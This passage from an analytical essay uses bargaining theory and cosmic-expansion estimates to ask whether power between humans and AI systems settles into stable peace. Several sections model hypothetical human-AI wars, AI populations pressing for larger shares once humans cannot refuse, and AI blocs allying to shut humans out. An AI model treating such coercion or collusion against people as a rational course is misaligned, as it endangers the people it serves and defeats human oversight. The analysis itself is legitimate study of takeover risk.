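The civilisation's territory therefore grows by 3% a year after a century of expansion, 0.3% after a thousand years, and 0.0003% after a million. Faster ships give it more territory at every date but the same percentage growth. Doubling the territory always takes about 26% of the time already spent expanding, so it takes another 26 years after the first century and another 2,600 years after the first ten thousand.

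The calculation assumes, not quite accurately, that useful matter is spread evenly and that each new settlement builds up its industry within some fixed time. The Milky Way is a disc, so once settlers have filled its thickness they can spread only sideways, and the growth rate falls to about 2/t. Between galaxies, there is almost nothing to settle for millions of light years. Ord estimates that matter starts to look evenly spread at a scale of about 300 million light years. Real expansion would probably come in bursts, but its long-run growth rate would still tend towards zero.

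This matters for stability because growth by building need not keep changing the balance of power. Suppose humans and AI systems agree to settle opposite halves of the sky, with human ships travelling at 40% of light speed and AI ships at 50%. The AI side would hold about twice as much territory as the human side after a century, and still about twice as much after a million years. A head start matters less over time. If both sides travel at the same speed but one leaves a century earlier, the side that leaves first holds eight times as much territory 200 years after it departs, but only 3% more after 10,000 years.

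Under exponential growth, a party with a higher growth rate pulls further ahead every year. The change from exponential to cubic growth is perhaps the best physical reason to expect ratios of power to settle while civilisation is still expanding. But this reason applies only if each side keeps to its own territory. If both raced for the same stars, the faster side would reach nearly all of them first.

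### Four timescales

Saturation can mean at least four different things, and the dates for them differ by a factor of a billion or more.

| What comes to an end | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of important designs | Years or decades after AGI | Thousands of years or more |
| Growth of industry in the solar system | 31 to 44 years after full automation | About 1,000 years at 3% growth |
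| Settlement of reachable galaxies | Half within 30 billion years, 99% within 100 billion | Much the same dates, but with fewer galaxies in reach |
| Contact between separate groups of galaxies | About 80 billion years, for ships limited to 2% of light speed | About 150 billion years, for light |

The fast and slow cases for settlement have the same dates because, on Ord's figures, slower ships reach proportionally nearer galaxies in the same time. Launching the ships could take far less time than the journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes directly from one star system to every reachable galaxy, instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself from local materials. They think this machine could weigh 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about one gram can build an oak tree. Most of the launch mass is fuel for stopping at the destination.

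Sending two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would take only six hours of the Sun's output, including losses in the collectors and the launch system. This assumes that each probe has a mass of 15 tonnes, leaves at 80% of light speed and brakes with fusion rockets. Probes that brake with fission rockets and leave at half the speed of light would need only about half an hour of the Sun's output, but would reach about 116 million galaxies. MacAskill's Forethought essay uses a similar estimate, that sending spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it would take minutes or hours of the Sun's output.

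These figures depend heavily on the mass of the copying machine. If it weighed 500 tonnes, an upper limit the paper takes from an earlier and more cautious design, the launches would need about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's full output. Armstrong and Sandberg identify the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of their plan. At these speeds, a tiny grain hits with the force of a grenade. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become difficult.

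Even 11,400 years is short on this scale. Ord calculates that waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. A civilisation would therefore lose very little by taking a few thousand years to decide who should get which galaxies, though fear of a rival leaving first might give it a reason to hurry.

The expansion of the universe will eventually separate the settlements. In about 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach any other group of galaxies. Ships that travel at 2% of light speed will lose that ability after about 80 billion years. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at roughly similar times. Before then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, and a war or an ideology that began in one could spread to another.

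For most settlers, two-way contact with home would end much sooner. A ship that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never get a message back to Earth. By Ord's estimate, about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance. Those on Earth could send instructions after the ships for a time, but they would never learn whether anyone had obeyed them. Any agreement with settlers in the other 18 billion galaxies would have to work without renegotiation or inspection from home.

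Isolation would be the most reliable protection from outside interference that physics offers, since no fleet or signal could cross the gap. It would not settle disputes inside a group. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time isolation begins, and humans and AI systems in the merged galaxy could still fight each other for as long as they had the energy to do it. An arrangement that depended on isolation alone would also have to survive ten times the present age of the universe before that isolation began.

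### When the designs might run out

The first date, for the discovery of important designs, is by far the least certain of the four. No formula can predict how many useful inventions remain or how much work each will take. Lloyd's limit implies that computers cannot improve forever, but not whether the last important improvement will arrive in fifty years or five thousand.

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill says he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not bring explosive technological progress, with society developing many important technologies within years or decades. In August 2025, he cited forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, under one definition of AGI. Karnofsky mentions an extrapolation by the researcher David Roodman, whose curve fitted to past economic growth reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky reads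 this as a forecast of the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits, and notes that whether the curve has the right shape is still debated.

Progress could be slow if research gets harder faster than the number of researchers rises. Karnofsky considers stagnation possible, along with explosion and collapse, but not the most likely future. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that AI and self-copying machines would become available within the next few millennia, because their argument about the absence of visible alien civilizations didn't require anything sooner. Karnofsky calculates that 2% economic growth could last no more than about 8,200 years, but invention could continue for much longer at a lower rate.

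Rapid progress in AI makes it easier to believe that technological maturity will come soon, but it isn't enough to estimate a date. Benchmarks generally compare an AI system with earlier systems or with human workers, so they don't measure how far AI is from its ceiling. Suppose some useful measure of AI capability doubles every year. AI would reach a ceiling a thousand times today's level in about ten years, but a ceiling a trillion times today's level would take about forty. The pace could also change, either because AI speeds up its own development or because the remaining problems are harder.

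Fast progress in AI also doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in everything else. A system that could do a century of theoretical work in a month might still have to wait for a telescope to collect light or a crop to grow, or wait ten years to learn whether a new alloy cracks in use. Better simulations could replace some of these tests, but others would still need real materials and time, particularly where nobody yet knew which details a simulation had to include.

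If the fast estimates are right, there might be no important designs left to discover within a century of AGI, and industry might be using the Sun's entire energy output by then. If the slow estimates are right, industry could fill the solar system in about a thousand years, while research continued for many thousands more. A new weapon could then still upset an arrangement between humans and AI long after rapid economic growth had ended.

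## How shifting power leads to renegotiation and war

The first premise of the argument for eventual stability is that shifts in relative power can lead to renegotiation and war. Bargaining theory lets us calculate how large a shift must be to cause a war, and whether peace follows once power stops shifting.

### Why a better deal than war exists

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why they don't avoid this loss by agreeing on a division beforehand. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

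More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. War is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

p − cA and p + cB.

The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The position of the range depends on p, so a shift in power can lead to renegotiation. If one player's chance of winning the $100 rises from 50% to 80%, war becomes worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other. An even split used to be better than war for both players, but the stronger player will now reject it. They can still settle peacefully on a new split that gives the stronger player more than $60.

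The result requires that the prize can be divided, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that both agree on the odds. If one of these conditions fails, war can break out even without a shift in power.

### Why the deal can fail

Unlike people splitting $100 once, the parties to a lasting arrangement must also consider what terms they will be able to get next year. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes parties who divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream, but this destroys some of it.

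Shifting power can lead to war through a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Suppose one side is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a war while it is weak, it offers its rival concessions. It can hand over today's benefits immediately, but the rest must come later, when it will be strong and have good reason to withhold them. Both sides can foresee this. If the benefits available today are too small, the rival does better to fight now, while its chances are good.

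The declining side can have a reason to fight even if it doesn't expect an attack. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. War can follow even if neither side is mistaken about the other or especially greedy. An AI population that would never attack humans could still ask for much more once humans had lost the means to refuse.

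### The condition for war

Suppose the benefits to be divided are worth 1 in every period, and a benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. The stream of benefits is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1−δ). The declining side would win a war with probability p1 today and p2 from tomorrow onwards. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and the declining side suffers a one-time loss of c from fighting, whenever the war happens.

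Fighting today is worth

p1/(1−δ) − c

to the declining side. If it waits, the most it can receive today is the entire benefit of 1. From tomorrow, the rising side concedes only what its rival could get by fighting then, which is p2/(1−δ) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p2/(1−δ) − c).

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives

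p1 − δp2 > (1−δ)(1 + (1−δ)c).

Fearon states the same condition in terms of the rising side's chances of winning. It applies as long as fighting tomorrow would be worth more than zero to the declining side, since neither side has to accept a deal worth less than zero.

If δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the whole stream is worth 10 and the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34. The declining side fights, because fighting is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth at most 3.7. If war also costs the rising side 1, that side can expect only 2 from it. Both would do better under a permanent 70–30 split, which would give the declining side 7 and the rising side 3. But the declining side can't rely on that split, because from tomorrow the rising side could cut the declining side's share to 30% without giving it a reason to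 fight.

Much smaller shifts can also lead to war. With the same numbers, a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 is enough, but a fall to 0.66 is not. This is partly because the model assumes that the rising side will keep everything that peace saves. Powell's condition instead allows for the most generous terms the rising side could credibly offer, under which it keeps only its own war value. War is then certain if the rising side's war value in the next period, after discounting, exceeds its current war value by more than the total amount that peace would save.

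In the example, the rising side's war value goes from 2 today to 5 tomorrow, which is worth 4.5 today. This rise of 2.5 is more than the 2 that peace would save, so the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 causes war even on generous terms. A fall to only 0.6 would not cause war on those terms. For shifts of intermediate size, then, peace depends on how the declining side expects a stronger partner to treat it.

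How well the prospect of losses deters war also depends on how generous the rising side is. Larger losses make fighting less attractive now, but they also make it less attractive later, which reduces what a selfish rising side has to concede. In the example, the declining side would still fight a selfish rival unless it expected to lose at least six periods' worth of all benefits in the war. If the rising side were as generous as it credibly could be, a loss of about 1.3 periods' worth to each side would be enough to keep the peace.

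### Slow shifts and dangerous concessions

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in ten equal steps instead of one. The left-hand side of the condition never rises above 0.097, so the declining side never has reason to fight. The rising side keeps the peace by conceding more in the early periods. It gives its rival 87% of the benefits in the first period, 60% in the tenth and 30% from then on.

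A rising side that wanted peace could therefore try to rise more slowly. Fearon notes that it may have reason to give away some of its new strength, and that European states sometimes did something similar when they gained territory and allowed their rivals "compensation". An AI population might, for example, hand humans control of some of its factories. This would be more convincing than a promise to be moderate later, because humans would have the factories at once.

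A concession can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. Powell reports a later model by Fearon in which each piece of territory slightly improves its owner's chances in war. The stronger side then takes one slice after another and the weaker side never fights, because no single slice is worth a war. Fighting can break out if one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly shifts the balance of power. Powell finds that the shift must be fairly large to cause war if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake.

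Even at technological maturity, concessions could shift power between humans and AI in the same way if humans handed over an army or a continent's power stations. If humans handed over power in a series of small transfers, they might never have a good moment to resist.

### What happens when power stops shifting

Suppose the chance of winning never changes, so that p1 and p2 both equal p. The left-hand side of the condition becomes (1−δ)p, which is at most 1−δ because p cannot be more than 1. The right-hand side is greater than 1−δ whenever war costs anything, so the condition for war fails for every constant p.

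With p fixed at 0.7, for example, the left-hand side is 0.07, which is less than 0.11. If war would reduce each side's total payoff by 1, both would prefer any steady division that gave the first side between 60% and 80% of the benefits to war. This is the strongest form of the claim that saturation brings peace. It doesn't require the two sides to be equal, to like each other or to trust each other's promises, because neither will be in a better position to break the deal later than it is now.

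However, the peace may be bad for the weaker side. A side with a 5% chance of winning would expect to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it might have to accept a settlement that gives it nothing. The theorem also allows the terms to change within the range that both sides prefer to war, perhaps because one side becomes the better negotiator.

Peace does not require relative power to be perfectly constant, so it could come before technological maturity, once growth had slowed enough. How much growth must slow depends on how patient the parties are. When the discount factor δ is 0.9, a side with a 0.7 chance of winning will tolerate a sudden fall in that chance of about four percentage points. When δ is 0.99, it will tolerate a fall of only about 0.3 of a point, because the one-off cost of war matters little next to such a long future. This is a problem for the maturity argument,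 since a mature civilisation might contain ageless parties who plan over millions of years.

Powell uses a different assumption about the damage from war that makes patience less dangerous. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of all benefits, very patient parties fight only over a shift in power larger than d/(1−d). If war would destroy 10% of all benefits, they fight only over a shift of more than 11 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Which assumption is better depends on the kind of damage. Survivors can rebuild a city within decades, a negligible delay for a party that plans over millions of years, but they can't recover fuel burned in the war.

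### Evidence from experiments and history

Historical evidence can't easily isolate a commitment problem, because real wars have many causes at once. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested the theory with people playing a bargaining game in a laboratory. Quek's dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), sets out the design. Two players bargain over a prize of 10 in two stages, and war at either stage ends the game and costs each player 2. The payoffs are:

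| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first stage, after costs | 3 | 3 |
| War in the second stage, after costs | 5 | 1 |
| Peace in both stages | A's final demand | The rest of the 10 |

Player A makes a demand in the first stage, and Player B accepts or fights. If B accepts, A can make a new demand in the second stage, when war has become much worse for B. A could then demand almost 9, leaving B only slightly more than the 1 it would get from war. If B foresees this, it should fight at once and get 3. In the comparison condition, A cannot change its demand, so B can safely accept any first demand that leaves it more than 3. Quek also varied whether players had private information about the cost of war, which gave four conditions in all.

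Players fought much more often when player A could raise the demand later. This effect persisted over repeated rounds and appeared whether players moved in turn or simultaneously. Private information did not significantly change how often they fought.

This is good evidence that people respond to commitment problems roughly as the theory predicts, at least when the stakes are small. It is less direct evidence about technological maturity, because war became more favourable to A in the second stage under both sets of rules. The experiment therefore compared enforceable deals with unenforceable ones, not shifting power with constant power. It suggests what a reliable enforcer, perhaps an AI system, might achieve while power is still shifting. The game also gives A no way to pay B in the first stage, whereas in Fearon's model an early payment is the rising side's main way to avoid war. In another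 experiment on power shifts, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated these wars when the rising side's first offer was large enough.

Quek's historical case is Japan in 1941, when the United States cut off all oil to the country. Japan depended on imports and could expect to grow weaker as its stocks ran down. Records of Japanese policy meetings before and after the embargo show leaders moving quickly towards war with the United States. The timing fits the theory, but the embargo was also a hostile act and could have strengthened the case for war in other ways.

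Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans, and they could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint because Russia would have had good reason to break it later. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

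### A human side that expects to be overtaken

Suppose humans today have a 95% chance of winning a struggle to shut down AI systems with goals of their own, and expect that chance to fall to 30% once the systems improve. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1 again, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.68, about six times the threshold for war. Even a fall of two percentage points would be enough to cause war. In this model, a confident human side has the strongest reason to act early, because it has the most to lose by waiting. The AI side would have good reason to offer large concessions at once or to accept limits on its growth.

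The model treats each party as a single decision-maker, though neither is likely to be one. Humans are divided into states, companies and individuals, and those who profit from AI may refuse to join a fight that would benefit humans as a whole. Each state might also wait for others to do the fighting. Humans could then lose power without fighting the war that the model predicts.

Divisions within a country can also cause a war that the model rules out. Powell considers a government that expects victory to help it stay in power. Suppose a country has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the prize, and whoever governs the country must give the opposition a fifth of the country's share. If the government has a 50% chance of keeping power after a peaceful deal but a 90% chance after a victory, it can expect about 0.47 of the prize from war and at most 0.37 from peace. So the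 government fights, although the country as a whole would do better with a deal.

The AI systems that make a promise may not be the ones that could later break it. A new generation with different aims might replace them within a year. Even a sincere promise would then give humans little security unless it also bound the systems' successors.

Nobody knows the probabilities either. No past war between humans and AI offers a guide, and outsiders can count data centres much more easily than they can judge what the systems inside can do. Uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting. In the example where the chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, a 15% risk of that fall is enough to make fighting today the better choice. But humans who didn't notice their decline would have no reason to fight early, and would discover the change only when they had to accept worse terms.

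The least realistic assumption may be that the only alternative to a deal is a war whose winner keeps everything forever. Shutting down a population of AI systems would not erase the knowledge of how to build them. A human victory might last only until somebody rebuilt the systems, which would then bargain from the stronger position they would have reached anyway. In the example of the fall from 0.7 to 0.4, such a victory would have to last at least eight periods for war to be better for humans than the most generous first transfer the AI side could make. If it lasted five, war would be worth about 3.1 to humans, and waiting would be worth up to 3.7.

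Humans might also have milder options, such as limiting the supply of chips, refusing to trade or slowing the development of new systems. If they could spread the same loss of power over ten periods instead of one, the model would no longer predict war, though humans would still end up with 30% of the benefits. An AI population that could settle places humans weren't using might gain more by leaving than by demanding a larger share of Earth.

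## Causes of conflict that remain when power is constant

In the bargaining model, constant power guarantees peace partly because the model leaves out other causes of war. There are only two sides, and both know the odds of winning. Neither gains by attacking first, they can divide whatever they might fight over, and their weapons cost nothing in peacetime. Technological maturity doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

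### Hidden strength and resolve

If both sides in Fearon's $100 example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational sides could disagree like this only if each knew something the other didn't, because the same information should lead them to the same estimate. In principle, they could share what they know, agree on the odds and avoid the war.

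Each side may do better by misleading the other. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and both agree that each has an even chance of winning it all in a war. War would cost side A $20, but A doesn't know whether it would cost side B $10 or $40. War is therefore worth $40 to B if its costs are low and $10 if they are high. If A offers $40, B accepts in either case and A keeps $60. If A offers just over $10, it keeps almost $90 when B's costs are high, but when they are low it has to fight, which is worth only $30. So A should gamble on the low offer if it thinks B's costs are probably high. Asking B won't help, because B would claim to have low costs either way. The signals that do convince, such as mobilising an army, tend to work because they create a real risk of war.

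In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

At technological maturity, everyone knows every important design, so nobody can hide an unknown weapon. A side could still hide the number and position of its weapons, its plans, and how much loss it would bear. But each side should learn more about the other over time. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than 25. He doubts that private information explains such long wars, because each side learns a lot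 about the other in a few years of fighting. Humans and AI systems that had lived together for thousands of years without new weapons might know each other at least as well. One exception is willingness to bear losses, which a mature AI system could perhaps edit in itself overnight without any outward sign.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Sometimes one side avoids war only while it still hopes the other will settle for less.

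### The advantage of striking first

The peace result also assumes that a side's chance of winning is the same whoever attacks. Suppose either side would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if it struck second, and that each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, whether or not it wins. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to each side. No division of the prize can give both sides that much, so at least one would gain by attacking first. In general, no division is safe if striking first raises a side's chance of winning (here by 0.4) by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 0.2).

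Fearon compares the problem of first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of a long future together doesn't deter either of them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. Powell treats the problem as a hidden shift in power, since a side that decides not to attack gives its rival the advantage of surprise. In this sense, power can shift from one moment to the next even if no one invents or builds anything.

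The advantage of striking first seems rarely to cause war on its own. Fearon observes that European leaders in 1914 put great weight on striking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to attacking first.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) shows how surprise can cause a long war even when military technology never changes. In their model, war is a series of battles. Each battle uses up resources and may destroy one side, but a side that attacks while the other holds its fire runs no risk of destruction in that battle. Peace therefore depends on the threat that a sneak attack would lead to a long war. If both sides would want to make peace soon after the attack, that threat isn't believable and a sneak attack becomes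 more tempting.

In one numerical example, two sides start with 30 units of resources each and dispute a prize worth 12. Every battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and has an 18% chance of destroying one of them. They fight twelve battles before peace becomes possible, by which time the total, including the prize, has fallen from 72 units to 48. An equal split then gives each side 24, less than it had before the war, and the chance that both sides survive to reach that split is only about 9%. If they start with 35 units each, they fight five more battles, because the winner takes whatever the loser has left and defeating a richer rival brings a larger gain.

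Great wealth at technological maturity would therefore not by itself make surprise attacks less likely. The model also suggests that a weak human side would find it hard to deter such attacks, because mutual threats are most effective when both sides could keep fighting for equally long. Maturity could make a dangerous military balance permanent. While invention continues, someone may find a defence against surprise attacks, but if the best possible weapons favour the attacker, no later discovery will change that.

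### Indivisible stakes and dangerous concessions

Some stakes seem impossible to share, such as a holy site or the final say over a constitution. If neither side will accept a smaller part or compensation, every settlement gives one side everything and the other nothing. Powell argues that this still doesn't explain war. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a site worth 100, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is worth 40 to each side, but tossing a coin for the site is worth 50. But the loser of the toss can still start a war worth 40, so both sides need a way to make the result binding.

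Taking turns might work without an enforcer. Suppose control of the site is worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ is again 0.9, so permanent control is worth 10. War is worth 4 to each side, while taking turns is worth about 5.3 to the side holding the site and 4.7 to the side waiting. Neither side gains by fighting, and the side holding the site has reason to hand it over if refusing would start a war. With these odds and this level of damage, the scheme works whenever δ is at least two-thirds, so patient parties should find it easier to share things they can't divide.

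Taking turns fails if possession makes the holder stronger. This is true of some of the most important stakes between humans and AI, such as command of an army or the power to shut AI systems down. A side that held either for one turn might use it to prevent the other side from ever getting a turn.

Concessions of this kind can upset an otherwise constant balance. Powell's finding that only a fairly large shift in power leads to war applies when the satisfied side makes the offers. If the side demanding change can make take-it-or-leave-it demands, even a small sudden jump in power can cause war between very patient parties. The side giving ground gets none of what is saved by avoiding war, so nothing makes up for its weaker position later.

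Maturity reduces this problem in one respect, because a side demands concessions only if it would rather fight than keep its present share. If the division already suits both sides when growth ends, neither has reason to demand the army or the mountain pass, and the problem does not arise unless something else later makes one of them dissatisfied.

### Accidents

A war can also start by mistake, even when the balance of power has not changed. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

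Small risks of accidental war add up over long periods. If the hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one such war in 10,000 years is about 63%. Steadily improving safety could keep the total risk low even over an unlimited time. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. At technological maturity, however, there are no better alarms or safeguards left to invent. The hazard rate might then stay at some low level, which would make an accidental war almost certain eventually.

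An accident need not become a full war if both sides want to stop, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example suggests that stopping can be difficult. If they miss their chance to settle after the twelfth battle, they must fight seven more before another chance comes. An accidental battle at that point would therefore lead to six deliberate ones, with about a 75% chance that one side is destroyed along the way. Better monitoring would reduce false alarms, and more time to check them would help, especially if neither side feared losing everything to a first strike.

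### When keeping the peace costs more than war

Costly deterrence is perhaps the most serious problem for the claim that constant power brings peace. It can lead to war even if both sides know all the facts, power never shifts and nobody makes a mistake. Most bargaining models include the losses from fighting but not the cost of the weapons that prevent it. Powell shows that once a model includes both, a side may prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely.

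He gives the example of President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but worried that paying for it indefinitely would "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship.

Suppose two sides share benefits worth 1 in every period, each spends 0.2 per period on arms, and δ is 0.9. They have 0.6 left to enjoy in each period, so peace is jointly worth

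(1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

If a war would leave one winner with no further need for arms, the winner could enjoy the whole 1 in every later period. Ignoring the short time spent fighting, the war is jointly worth

1/(1 − 0.9) − C = 10 − C,

where C is its total cost to the two sides. War is jointly better whenever C is less than 4.

War is jointly better than an armed peace when the two sides' expected gains from war add up to more than the 6 left over from the peace, even though the loser gets nothing. No division of the 6 can then give each side as much as it expects from fighting, so at least one side will always prefer war, and one side is enough to start it. If the sides are equally strong and share the benefits equally, peace is worth 3 to each, and war is worth 5 minus that side's own costs. If an AI population would win nine times in ten, war is worth 9 to it, minus its own costs.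 Humans could then offer it all 6 and still fail to satisfy it, unless war would cost it at least 3.

#### Why patience can make this worse

With arms spending of 0.4 per period in total, war is jointly better if it costs less than

0.4/(1 − δ).

This threshold is 4 when δ is 0.9, 40 when δ is 0.99 and 400 when δ is 0.999. The more the parties care about the distant future, the more they will give up today to end a permanent expense. Ageless parties might therefore have more reason to fight than mortal ones, even when power is constant.

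As with shifts in power, permanent damage changes this result. At every level of patience, the threshold is 40% of the value of the whole stream, so a war that destroyed half of all future benefits would never be jointly better. Powell assumes permanent damage here too. For very patient parties, his condition says that at least one side prefers war if

d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d)a,

where d is the fraction destroyed, m1 and m2 are the two sides' arms spending, and a is the advantage of being the one to rearm and attack. More exactly, a is the difference between side 1's chance of winning if it rearms and attacks and its chance if side 2 does so. With spending of 0.2 each and no such advantage, the threshold is 0.4. If those chances are 0.6 and 0.4, a is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.5. Costly deterrence and the advantage of attacking first therefore reinforce each other.

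#### Why the two sides don't simply disarm

If both sides gave up their arms, peace would be worth 10 to them jointly, and any war would be a waste. But each could then cheat by rearming and attacking, which is why Powell regards costly deterrence as another commitment problem. A partial cut would also help if it left enough arms to deter an attack. If 0.05 each were enough, peace would be worth 9, and war would be jointly better only if it cost less than 1. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's view, peace always depends on a believable threat to punish an attack, so too deep a cut could cause the war it was meant to prevent. The weaker side could also disarm alone, but would then have to accept whatever terms the stronger side later chose.

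#### How likely the conditions are

A war may not end the need for arms. By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory for either side. Suppose a war between humans and AI had the same chance of total victory, about 36%, and otherwise led back to the same armed peace. The two sides would then be jointly better off fighting than staying in the armed peace only if the war cost less than about 1.4. The 36% figure is a rough guide, because few of those states were trying to eliminate their rivals. Even after a complete victory, the winner might split into factions that armed against each other.

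War also ends any trade between the two sides. *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) analyses a choice between war, which removes the need for future arms, and a settlement, which avoids destruction and allows trade. In the example above, if trade added 0.1 per period to what the two sides could enjoy, peace would be worth 7 and the threshold would fall from 4 to 3. Trade would give peace little protection if AI systems no longer needed anything that humans made.

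The example also assumes that neither side minds risk. Suppose instead that a side values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last. In the equal case, the certain 3 it gets from peace is worth about 1.73 to it. Even a war that destroyed no resources would offer only a 50% chance of 10, worth about 1.58 on average, so this side would not start one. Most humans probably feel this way about their living standards, and more strongly about their survival. An AI population that valued a second galaxy as much as the first would not have this reason for caution.

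The risk of war also depends on how expensive deterrence is. Countries today spend a little over 2% of global output on their armed forces. By the same reasoning, a war to eliminate that expense would be justified only if it destroyed less than about 2% of everything the parties would ever have, and major wars usually seem to destroy much more. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept up an expensive armed peace for decades without the war that Eisenhower feared. Costly deterrence would be a serious danger at maturity only if arms took a much larger share of output, which depends on how cheaply the best weapons can defend territory. In that case, no later invention would make deterrence cheaper, so neither side could hope that waiting would solve the problem.

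### Three parties and changing coalitions

The endless reshuffling that can happen when three groups divide resources by majority vote doesn't require an actual vote. It can also happen if any two parties together can force terms on the third. Suppose humans and two AI blocs, A and B, are in this position and divide resources worth 1 per period. An equal split then leads to the following sequence:

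| Humans | Bloc A | Bloc B | Who prefers the next division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Humans and A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A and B |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Humans and B |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Humans and A, who go back to 0.5 each |

The last three divisions can repeat forever. No other division would be safe either, because any two parties can take what the third has and share it between them.

Alliances can keep shifting even when the parties are not equally strong. If AI blocs A and B each have 45% of all military power and humans have 10%, any two still outweigh the third. Humans would then have as much to offer a partner as either AI bloc, but their position would be insecure because A and B could also ally against them. If A grew to 55%, it could dictate terms alone and the alliances would stop shifting, probably to the disadvantage of humans.

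#### Repeated dealings

Parties who expect to meet again may be less willing to abandon a partner. Suppose A and B split a total of 1 equally each period, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and any betrayal would start a cycle in which each party averages a third per period. Keeping the partnership is worth 5 to A. If humans offered A the full 1 for a single period, betrayal would be worth 4, with 1 from that period and 3 from the cycle that follows, so A should stay with B.

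This stability may not help humans. Under an equal split, each of the three parties gets about 3.33 in total. Two parties that shut out the third would each get 0.5 in the first period and an average of 1/3 per period afterwards, for a total of 3.5. The equal split therefore fails unless the later bargaining would reduce each party's payoff by at least about 0.02 per period. On these assumptions, repeated dealings make an exclusive partnership between the AI blocs more stable than an equal split among all three parties.

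Even that partnership depends on what A expects to happen after it leaves. If humans could offer A 0.6 in every period and A believed the offer would last, the new partnership would be worth 6 to A. B could threaten endless instability, but A and humans would have to carry out that threat, and both would rather stay in a stable partnership. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's threat of a long war has the same weakness, because those who would have to fight it would rather make a new deal.

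#### Rules and switching costs

A constitution could limit who may propose a new division and when. If every change needed unanimous consent, no party could lose its share without agreeing to it. A weaker rule might allow only a fixed number of votes. But if voting stopped after the third row of the table, humans would end up with nothing, so whoever chose the stopping point would largely choose the winners. Any two parties strong enough to impose a division might also be strong enough to change these rules, so the rules help only if something protects them from such majorities.

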